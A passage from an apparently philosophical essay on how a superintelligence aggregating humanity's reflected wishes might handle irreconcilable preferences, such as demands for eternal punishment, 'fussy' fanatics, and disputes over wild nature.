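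If 11% of humanity still wanted some people to be punished eternally after reflection, refusing would disappoint 880 million people. Granting the wish would mean tormenting at least 80 million, since the people who gave the three answers thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Most of the 880 million could probably live very good lives without it, as many people do today even though some murderers die unpunished. But some of them may be content only because they expect God to punish wrongdoers, and they might mind much more if they learned that nobody would.

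Fanatics could lose far more if their wishes were refused. Althaus and his co-authors describe them as having "fussy" preferences, meaning that they consider almost every possible arrangement of matter immoral, even one full of happy people. Giving a fanatic his own galaxy would not satisfy him if he could not bear what happened in the others. If the ASI let him do as he liked in his galaxy, even one fanatic could cause enormous harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes this point about fanatics who control just 1% of the accessible universe. Under a bargaining rule like the one Cederborg criticised, a tiny group of fanatics could hurt nearly everyone.

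A few irreconcilable wishes seem very likely to survive reflection, unless it removes them from everyone for the same reason. It seems much less likely that hundreds of millions of people would still need others to suffer, because so much present hostility comes from fear, poverty, bad company or mistakes. But the evidence is almost entirely about hostility, and hostile wishes may not cause the largest conflicts. Survey researchers seldom ask people what the far future should contain. Suppose that after reflection, 1% of humanity needed wild nature, with its predators and parasites, to exist somewhere, another 1% needed it to exist nowhere, and nobody in either group wished anyone harm. There would be 80 million people on each side.
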